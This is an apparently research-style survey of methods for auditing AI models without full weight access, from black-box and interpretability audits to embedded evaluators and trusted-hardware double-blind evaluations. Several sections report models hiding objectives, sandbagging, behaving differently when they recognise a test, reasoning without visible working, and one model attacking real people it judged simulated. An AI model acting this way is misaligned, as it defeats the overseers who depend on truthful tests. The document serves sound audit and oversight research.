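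Researchers have since planted faults in models and checked who could find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are easier to interpret, could reveal the objective, while simply asking the model could not. But one model and four teams are too few to separate the value of access from the effects of skill and luck.

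Taylor and colleagues included two sandbagging models and three harmless ones in their game. To make it harder, they gave two of the harmless models odd quirks, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language. The testers first had 160 person-hours with the weights but could not train the models or use gradients. They relied mainly on prompts and transcripts, and classified one model out of five correctly. The only model they recommended deploying was a sandbagger. Deception probes flagged that model, but they also reacted to the quirks in harmless ones, and the testers didn't trust the probes.

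With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, the team classified two of the five models correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one harmless model, but it lost confidence in its one earlier success. Later analysis suggested that fine-tuning that model on the hacking task where it was underperforming would have exposed it, but the team had run out of time. Fine-tuning also improved some harmless models, so a rise in scores does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

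Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat each audit 16 times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, and compared different sets of tools. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text without the usual chat format. A similar tool that started the target's answer for it scored 51.6%, and one that had the target write the user's next message scored 53.2%.

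White-box tools helped much less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. These weak results were partly due to the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming test cases, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

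In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking of methods for models that kept secrets. One model had learned the user's gender and used it in its advice, but denied knowing it. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" worked best. Reading its internal state also helped consistently, but less.

All of these successful methods count as black-box, but they require the tester to control the raw text, including the markers that show who is speaking, and many chat services don't allow that. A split model could allow it if the software in front of it doesn't impose a chat format, because the first stage of the pipeline can process any sequence of tokens.

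Prompts also seem to miss some faults almost completely. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held suitable views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Five standard prompting techniques never found it when the auditors didn't know which politician was involved, even if they knew what kind of user triggered it. Once they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools, which might have failed too.

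Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out poisoned examples even when they were a small fraction of the total, although less precisely. This supports Long's argument that an open training process helps outsiders spot poisoning. Auditors of a publicly trained model can inspect its training data, which closed companies rarely allow.

For a split model, losing fine-tuning currently looks more serious than losing access to activations. Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities that prompting missed, whereas testers often don't yet know how to use what they read inside a model well. This could change as the tools improve. The planted faults were also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops gradually. The results from prompting should carry over to a split model, because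 splitting the weights doesn't change its answers, but the other results carry over only if the holders cooperate.

### Models that recognise a test

A black-box test shows how a model behaves in practice only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That has become harder to assume. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

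A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. Using tools that read the model's internal state, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A tester who can only send prompts cannot make this measurement. As cheema points out, the measurement does not show whether the choices became better or worse.

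Safety tests can make a model look better or worse than it would in real use. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed. This is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely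 mentioning a test made no significant difference, because the added line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose.

Auditors who can't see a model's activations have often relied on the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this is becoming a poorer substitute. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and did so without any written working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. A model can therefore do more of the reasoning that an auditor wants to see without writing it down.

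An auditor of a split model could make her tests less conspicuous by buying queries like any other user and mixing them with ordinary requests. But she would then have to test the model with its filters on, instead of the special version that shows its full abilities.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

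## Having the weight holders run the tester's code

A tester who needs more than prompts but can't have the weights can send her experiment to whoever holds them. This is a form of structured access, which Shevlane (2022) proposed as a general way to release AI systems.

The developer keeps two kinds of control. It sets rules for who may use the model and for what purpose, and it stops users from escaping those rules by modifying the model or building their own. Publishing the weights permanently gives up both. Shevlane describes a failed compromise at Microsoft, where researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

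Shevlane writes mostly about ordinary users, but one suggestion applies directly to auditors. A researcher could upload a tool that automates an interpretability analysis, and the developer would run it on the private model and return the results. Shevlane leaves open how deep such an analysis could go before it revealed too much. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager called for research interfaces that are more transparent than commercial ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) cites that call and describes a working system that lets outsiders read and change activations and compute gradients.

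### Sending an experiment to a shared model

NNsight is a programming library for writing experiments on a model's internals. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service that keeps large open models loaded on a cluster of machines and runs those experiments for many researchers at once. They were created partly because interpretability research had fallen behind the available models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, although much better open models were available.

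This short experiment, adapted from one of theirs, reads one activation in the model Llama-3.1-8B and then changes it.

```
unit = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    old = unit.input[:, -1, 394].clone().save()
    unit.input[:, -1, 394] = 10
    answer = lm.output.save()
```

The first line selects a location in the model. The third reads neuron 394 at the last token of the prompt, the fourth sets it to 10, and the fifth requests the model's output. The published version sets three neurons to 10, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

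Nothing runs while the tester writes these lines. The rest happens in this order:

1. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a record of every operation she has added, where it reads from the model and where it writes back.
2. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
3. A head machine passes the graph to every other machine that holds part of the model. Each one has the full graph but only a slice of the weights.
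4. The machines run the model with her operations inserted.
5. The head machine collects the values she marked with "save", and her computer downloads them. Everything else stays on the cluster.

The graph cannot contain loops. A tester can copy a value from layer 5 into layer 20, but she can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has already finished.

Running the tester's code this way adds little overhead. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. On a single machine, NNsight took 0.335 seconds for 32 examples on Llama-3.1-8B, while three older libraries took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds. Running the experiment remotely added roughly the same delay whatever the model's size. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, the remote run was faster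 than one on the researchers' own machine. It also avoided the wait to load the model, which grows with the model's size.

Petals, the volunteer network, instead sends the residual stream to the tester, who changes it on her own computer and sends it back. Petals and NDIF performed about equally well on ordinary queries, but NDIF was much faster when the tester intervened, because Petals had to transfer so much data. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, with 8,192 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the stream is about 10 megabytes. At the 60 megabytes per second used in the comparison, sending it to the tester and back takes about a third of a second, and each further intervention point adds another round trip.

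The third step is the most encouraging for a split model. NDIF can serve Llama 3.1 405B, which needs many machines, and the tester doesn't have to know how its weights are divided. But a single operator runs all those machines, and anyone may download the models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could offer the same access to closed models.

### Asking the owner to approve the code

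NDIF runs any valid graph an authorised user submits, but a company with secrets to protect may want to read the code first. PySyft, a library from the nonprofit OpenMined, is built around that review. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried PySyft with OpenMined on a private set of training data.

1. The evaluator receives mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
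2. She writes her analysis and tests it on the mock data.
3. She submits the code to the owner.
4. The owner reads it, and either asks for changes or approves it.
5. The owner runs the approved code on the real data, inspects the results and decides what to release.

In the trial, the evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about dangerous organisms. The test used three relatively harmless stand-ins: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV. EleutherAI held more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but some, from the UK's AISI, contained a lot of sensitive material about these organisms. The evaluator's code ranked documents by how strongly they featured each search term.

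The search for "subtilis" found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. The searches for "influenza" and "RSV" found 57% and 60%, but only 21% and 11% of what they returned was relevant. The searches showed that the material was there, which was what the evaluator wanted to know. Improving them was harder because she received only a summary. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, but someone had to read them to find that out. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works before they send it to run on data they can't see.

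The trial covered training data, not a model, and EleutherAI lists activations, gradients and weights as things to try next. It also leaves for later the larger problem of how the evaluator can know that the owner ran the approved code on the promised data. Running PySyft inside a TEE is one possible answer.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Testers can also send people instead of code. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than any other described here. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that six METR staff have company computers, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not get customer data, legally privileged material or, by default, details of the models' architecture. Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture is that evaluators also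 work with other companies and that architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. It matters more in interpretability, where a tester has to know which part of the model she is reading, but Anthropic can approve exceptions.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may disclose what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

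Those rights did not produce a fuller public record. METR produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it, but Anthropic cut nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more of that assessment on trust. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted evidence. The most likely explanation for the redactions is that evaluators with deeper access see more secrets, whereas the earlier review was based on a single internal report.

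OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Their access depends on the task. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it can include source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control.

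Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

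NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes two restrictions that critics object to. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

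The criticism matters because much of what evaluators learn comes from documents and conversations. 春夏冬 notes that when the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than its public information suggested, which no experiment on the weights would have shown.

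### What the results give away

The tester can learn something about the weights from each result she receives. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from output probabilities alone. The toy model shows how such an attack begins. Suppose it has a third word, "maybe", whose score is the sum of the other two. A final stream of (7, 6) gives scores of 7, 6 and 13, and a stream of (1, 2) gives 1, 2 and 3. After seeing enough of these lists, an outsider notices that the third score is always the sum of the first two, so the stream must contain only two numbers.

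Rounding makes this harder. A stream of (7.4, 6.4) gives 7.4, 6.4 and 13.8, which round to 7, 6 and 14, so the pattern no longer fits exactly. But rounding errors tend to average out. If they behave like random noise, removing one decimal place means the attacker needs about a hundred times as many readings for the same accuracy. That delay is useful, but it won't stop an attacker with unlimited queries.

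A stronger limit comes from counting how much information leaves the system. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. If weights and results both use 16 bits per number, and the weights can't be compressed, an exact copy needs at least this many queries:

| What each query returns | Fewest queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 numbers leaving the matrix for one token | 4,096 |
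| 20 numbers | About 840,000 |
| One number | 16.8 million |
| One yes or no | 268 million |

A tester limited to 1,000 numbers a day would need 46 years to copy this one matrix. The limit applies even if she hides weights in the digits of an average and the reviewer doesn't notice. It doesn't prevent imitation, where someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. Shevlane suggests query quotas to counter this, although any paying customer of a public service can attempt it too.

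Capping how many numbers the tester receives makes more sense than capping how many queries she runs. If she needs 3,000 answers to measure a failure rate, she can have them scored on the holder's machines and receive one percentage. She can also train a probe there and receive only its accuracy, not the thousands of numbers in the probe itself.

Aggregation suits a tester who already knows what to measure, but not one who is still exploring, as the evaluator in the EleutherAI trial found when she couldn't see the missed documents. Interpretability involves a lot of exploration, so a holder who releases only summaries will protect the weights well but get a weaker audit. Releasing detailed activations from a few chosen places in the model, with a cap on the total released, seems a reasonable compromise.

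### When there is no owner to ask

All these arrangements rely on an owner who can approve the work and carry it out. A model split among strangers would need other ways to do both, plus a way to catch holders who return false results. The design below is inferred from the systems above, none of which has used it.

Running the experiment looks like the easier part. In a pipeline, each holder needs only the operations that touch her own layers. If the tester copies a value from layer 5 into layer 20, the value can travel forward with the residual stream, and the ban on loops means it never has to travel back. The tester could develop her code on a small model with the same architecture and random weights, much as PySyft users work with mock data. She would already know the architecture, because a public network has to give it to its participants, whereas METR's team doesn't get it by default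 at Anthropic.

The tester could instead use the Petals method and edit the stream herself between stages, so nobody else has to run her code. This is slower, and it gives her the raw stream, which exposes more than a summary would. In an unextractable model, the transforms would also disguise what she sees.

Shevlane suggests a central body that would set access rules for models from many developers. A network could have a panel of its own participants vote on whether to approve each experiment. Suppose it picks 15 computers at random and requires 10 of their owners to vote yes. An attacker who runs a tenth of the computers has about 2 chances in 10 million of getting 10 seats, enough to approve an experiment that steals the weights. If she runs a third of the computers, her chance rises to 0.9%. A single company that runs most of the network, as Pluralis did early in its 8B run, would win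 the vote.

The high threshold also makes audits easy to block, because six refusals are enough. If each member independently approves with probability 0.8, the audit goes ahead 94% of the time, but at 0.6 this falls to 40%. The network could avoid many of these votes by agreeing in advance to run any experiment under a fixed output cap automatically. Software can check an intervention graph against the cap by counting the values it returns, which is much harder with arbitrary code. The panel can check the code without seeing the prompts, so the tester can withhold them until the run.

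A holder might still return false values, perhaps to hide a fault that would cost her income. The tester can send the same job to several copies of a stage and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Suppose three of the ten holders of a stage collude to give the same false answer. If the tester compares three holders chosen at random, the chance of picking all three liars, and so missing the false answer, is 1 in 120. With three liars in each of eight stages, the chance of this happening in at least one stage is about 6.5%. Comparing four copies of each stage would always expose the liars, but would take four times as much computation as running the job once.

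This is an advantage over a single company, where the tester has no independent copy to compare. The advantage disappears if all the holders of a stage lie together, which their shared financial interest makes more plausible. The tester could also send the stream that one holder reports to a different holder of the next stage and check that the final answer matches the network's usual one. This would catch a holder who reports one stream and passes on another, but not one who reports and passes on the same altered stream. Cryptographic proofs of honest execution would be stronger than either check.

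In a pipeline, the holders have readable weights on their own machines, so if enough of them cooperate to cover every stage, they can run any experiment they like, whatever the panel decided. Shevlane argues that structured access works best when the model sits on a server its users can't touch, and that software on somebody's own computer is much harder to control. A vote can bind the holders only if the weights are in a form they can't use without the panel's approval.

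## Running tests inside protected hardware

With a trusted execution environment, the holders can encrypt their weights so that only a protected chip running software they have checked can decrypt them.

### How a TEE proves what it is running

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a cloud company could cheat a customer who rents its machines. The company could read her data, or it could run a different program from the one she asked for and send back false results. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent both.

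The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory. That key disappears when the TEE stops.

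Proving which software is running takes four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. To measure software is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints. The report also includes a new public key, created inside the TEE, and a random number that the user has just sent.
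3. The user checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprints with the ones she expects.
4. If everything matches, she encrypts her data so that only this TEE can read it, and sends it.

The random number shows that the report is new, not a copy from before somebody changed the software. The public key prevents the host from showing a genuine report from one machine while sending her data to another.

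This example uses small numbers to show how a chip combines fingerprints. Suppose the firmware, operating system and test program have the fingerprints 12, 30 and 7. Starting from zero, the chip multiplies its running total by 10, adds the next fingerprint and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The total goes from 12 to 53 to 52. If someone alters the operating system and its fingerprint becomes 31, the total goes from 12 to 54 to 62. The final total changes even though the test program is the same. Real hashes are so long that nobody can feasibly find altered software with the same fingerprint.

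The user also needs to know what the right fingerprints are. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles it gets the same file and can calculate the fingerprint independently. A single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that with closed software, a matching fingerprint shows only that a particular program is running, and the user has to take the developer's word for what it does. For example, Hazy Research's private chat system, described in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), ran on a protected machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but part of the underlying software was closed, so users still had to trust Azure.

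The chip's lowest-level code is closed too, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for it, as they already do when they accept the chip's signature. The chip's report includes the version of this code, so a user can refuse a chip that lacks a security update.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the operating system allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed its report. Operating systems for TEEs therefore leave out support for remote logins, keyboards and screens. Bugs are harder to exclude. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attackers getting into TEE-based services through faulty or bypassed software. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) advises developers never to trust data that the chip's report doesn't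 cover.

### Two parties and one machine

An ordinary TEE customer wants protection from the cloud company. In an audit, the two customers also want protection from each other. Bucknall and colleagues call for this mutual privacy.

Trask, Messing and colleagues explain the solution with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One millionaire starts a TEE with a short public program that accepts two balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and then send their balances.

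An audit can work in the same way. For the toy model, the owner would send the sixteen weights, the tester would send prompts with the correct answers, and the program would return the percentage the model got right. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a similar benchmarking platform, in which each side encrypts its material with the TEE's public key. They tested it with public models and datasets, so the tests involved no real secrets.

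Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, went further in checking what the TEE does with the material. In their system, one party owns a private adapter (the small matrices that low-rank adaptation adds to a public model) and the other has confidential prompts. Each opens a separate connection, sends a random number and checks the attestation. The first party then releases the key that decrypts the adapter, and the second can send prompts.

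Li and colleagues' software checks the file's fingerprint in memory and then loads that same copy, to prevent anyone from swapping the file after the check. They also switched the adapter off to confirm that it had been affecting the answers. On 400 dialogue tasks, each of three protected models gave the same output, token for token, as it did without the protective service on the same machine. When they ran the largest of the three on a different processor, 4 of the 400 outputs changed. This suggests that the protection need not change a test result, although different hardware can change it slightly.

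Before one run, an automatic update changed three entries in the machine's boot menu. The hardware's security status was still up to date, but the fingerprints no longer matched, so the owner's software did not release the key.

### The 2024 pilot

In 2024, OpenMined ran an early trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. It tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation when each wanted to keep its material private. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the protected hardware used, a rented Azure machine with an AMD processor and an H100, Nvidia's first graphics processor with such protection.

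As in EleutherAI's trial, a researcher prepared and submitted the evaluation code through PySyft, but here both organisations had to approve it. They then sent their material over encrypted connections to a trusted execution environment, which ran the evaluation, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with all the participants on a call. Transferring the material, running the evaluation and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent almost all the rest agreeing on what to run. They found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

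The two organisations reached an agreement quickly, in half an hour, but neither was risking anything valuable. A real model and a confidential test would need a more careful review. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would probably want to hide. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest using NNsight, which would let a researcher propose an experiment without seeing all of the model's code.

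### Publishing a result that others can check

In the 2024 pilot, only the researcher who proposed the evaluation received its result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that lets the public check a result too. It has three stages:

1. The model's provider can first send the full model to a TEE for quantization, which rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. The TEE publishes a signed statement with the fingerprints of the original and the smaller model.
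2. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data. The auditor sends these to a new TEE, and the provider sends the model, each after checking the attestation. The TEE runs the tests and publishes one overall result, with a signed statement linking it to the fingerprints of the model, code and data.
3. A user later talks to the model in another TEE, which checks that its fingerprint matches the published statement.

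During the audit, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated area where neither its code nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system. The provider never sees the tests, so it relies on a strict limit on the result's length to protect against an auditor who hides weights in the result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. They used 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (exam-style questions), XSum (requests for short summaries of news articles), and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke an offensive answer).

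| Benchmark and measure | 4-bit model in the TEE | 4-bit model without a TEE | 16-bit model on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to a reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE seems to have made little or no difference to the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an MMLU score by about four percentage points in either direction. The same 4-bit model scored 48.6% in another run without a TEE, on a machine with more processor cores.

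The 16-bit model did better on MMLU and XSum, but rounding may not explain all of the difference, because the context length also changed. The scoring program couldn't read the format of about a tenth of the MMLU answers from the TEE. Leaving those out raised the score to 57.4%.

Schnabl and colleagues also compared different levels of rounding outside the TEE. Among the readable MMLU answers, the 4-bit model got 56.2% right and the 8-bit model 57.5%. The 2-bit model did worse mainly because it gave more unreadable answers. Similarity scores for the summaries were 0.443 at 2 bits, 0.488 at 4 bits and 0.49 at 8 bits, so most of the drop came from going below 4 bits.

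The number of toxic answers hardly changed, at 10, 12 and 11 out of 500. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that rounding may have little effect on toxicity, but the counts are so small that the test could miss a 50% increase in the true rate. The signed statement proves that the smaller model came from the larger one, but not that they share the same faults, so a safety audit should test the model at the precision users will get.

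### Gemini and two sets of unseen prompts

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which each side kept something secret from the other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it double-blind because Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The evaluators did know they were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

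Two organisations tested the model separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts, from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for harmful content relevant to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses to their prompts themselves.

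The AVERI test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. Whoever starts such a machine can switch it off but should have no other special power over the evaluation.

Google also had secrets in the code that runs Gemini, which made a full review impossible. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose using an allow-list. The owner shows the evaluator most of the code and hides the secret parts. Software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, and none that could send data out of the TEE. The operations are public, so the list doesn't reveal how the owner combines them, which is the secret. An evaluator can hide parts of her scoring code in the same way, as long as those parts can't reveal the model either.

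The allow-list would stop hidden code from sending the questions to Google, but it would not show that the code runs Gemini the same way Google's public service does. An owner could use only permitted operations and still hide a step that makes the model more cautious during a test.

In the trial, rewriting all of Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code went uninspected and fell outside the allow-list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google had published the operating system's source code and expected fingerprints, but outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact version because the build process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

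Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and helped produce the evidence that the evaluators' prompts were safe. A TEE normally protects a customer unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. This protection is less reassuring when the cloud company is the other party in the audit. Nothing suggests that Google misused its position, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than Google had to trust them. Using another company's cloud would reduce this imbalance, but Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's machines.

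Trask, Messing and colleagues didn't publish the scores or the number of prompts, so readers can't use the trial to judge how safe Gemini is. The trial does show that a large company will let outsiders test a proprietary model in this way. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined to run evaluations using PySyft.

Imamura proposes a way to check code that nobody outside the company may read. It uses two public programs, each running in a TEE:

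1. The builder compiles the private source code and signs a statement linking the fingerprint of the source to the fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The auditor program runs automated checks on the same source code and signs the results.
3. An evaluator confirms that both statements refer to the same source, and that the finished program is the one now running.

The prototype covers only the auditing step, running a standard security scanner on a Python script. A developer could run many checks and publish only the good results, so Imamura advises evaluators to decide in advance which checks they require. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests having a public AI model review the private code instead, which would give "a soft guarantee". Either method might have checked the part of Gemini's code that nobody outside Google could inspect, though a developer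 who wanted to hide a leak could test their code against the same checks first.

### From fixed prompts to a real investigation

These trials all ran prompts that the evaluators had prepared in advance, and none let the tester revise them after reading the answers, as a red-teamer would. If every revision needed an approval process like the one in the 2024 pilot, 50 revisions would take about 23 hours.

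The parties could avoid this by approving a program that accepts new prompts during the test. The service built by Li and colleagues already lets a client send prompts over an encrypted connection after checking the TEE once. The parties could also put an AI investigator inside the TEE. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI agent that audits private material under this kind of protection, although the agent still relies on outside AI services. An agent like the one Sheshadri and colleagues used to find hidden behaviours could question a model in the same way. The audit would be more private if the agent's own weights were in the TEE too.

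The trials didn't include interpretability or fine-tuning either. Neither faces a basic technical obstacle, because the approved software can access the weights while the TEE is running. That software could read activations, take gradients or train a temporary copy. The parties would still have to agree on how much information the tester may take away, and the output caps that suit a model on a company's servers would also work here.

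Fine-tuning tests may benefit most from running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the TEE can guarantee that the altered copy of the model cannot be recovered afterwards. If the software never releases that copy or saves it to disk, shutting down the TEE destroys the only key that could decrypt it.

Model size is a more serious limit for now. Each of the three trials ran the model on one machine. A 405-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form takes up 810 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that TEEs for evaluation were one to four years away, and noted that the H100 protected only single-chip setups. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts data moving between the CPU and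 the GPUs, and between GPUs. A user can check the whole system through attestation.

Running tests on several graphics processors in one server is still much simpler than running them on a model spread over many machines. Trask, Messing and colleagues list large protected clusters as their next goal. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that such clusters might leak information through the timing of messages between their processors, even if the messages are encrypted.

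### Putting a split model into a TEE

In all three trials, one party supplied a complete model. If the weights are split among strangers, the holders would first have to bring the shards together. Nobody appears to have tried this with a TEE, but the procedure used by Li and colleagues could extend from two parties to many:

1. The holders and the tester agree on public software that will assemble the model, run the tests and limit what comes out.
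2. Somebody starts a TEE with that software.
3. One holder of each stage checks the attestation independently, encrypts her shard and sends it.
4. The tester makes the same checks and sends her prompts or code.
5. The TEE checks the shards against fingerprints that the holders have agreed on, assembles the model, runs the tests, releases the permitted results and shuts down.

The toy model would need two holders, each sending eight weights. For an unextractable model, the holders would also have to copy their shards between the same two rounds of transforms. Once the shards are inside the TEE, the tester can use them without further transforms. She could check the assembled model by giving it and the network the same ordinary prompts and comparing their answers.

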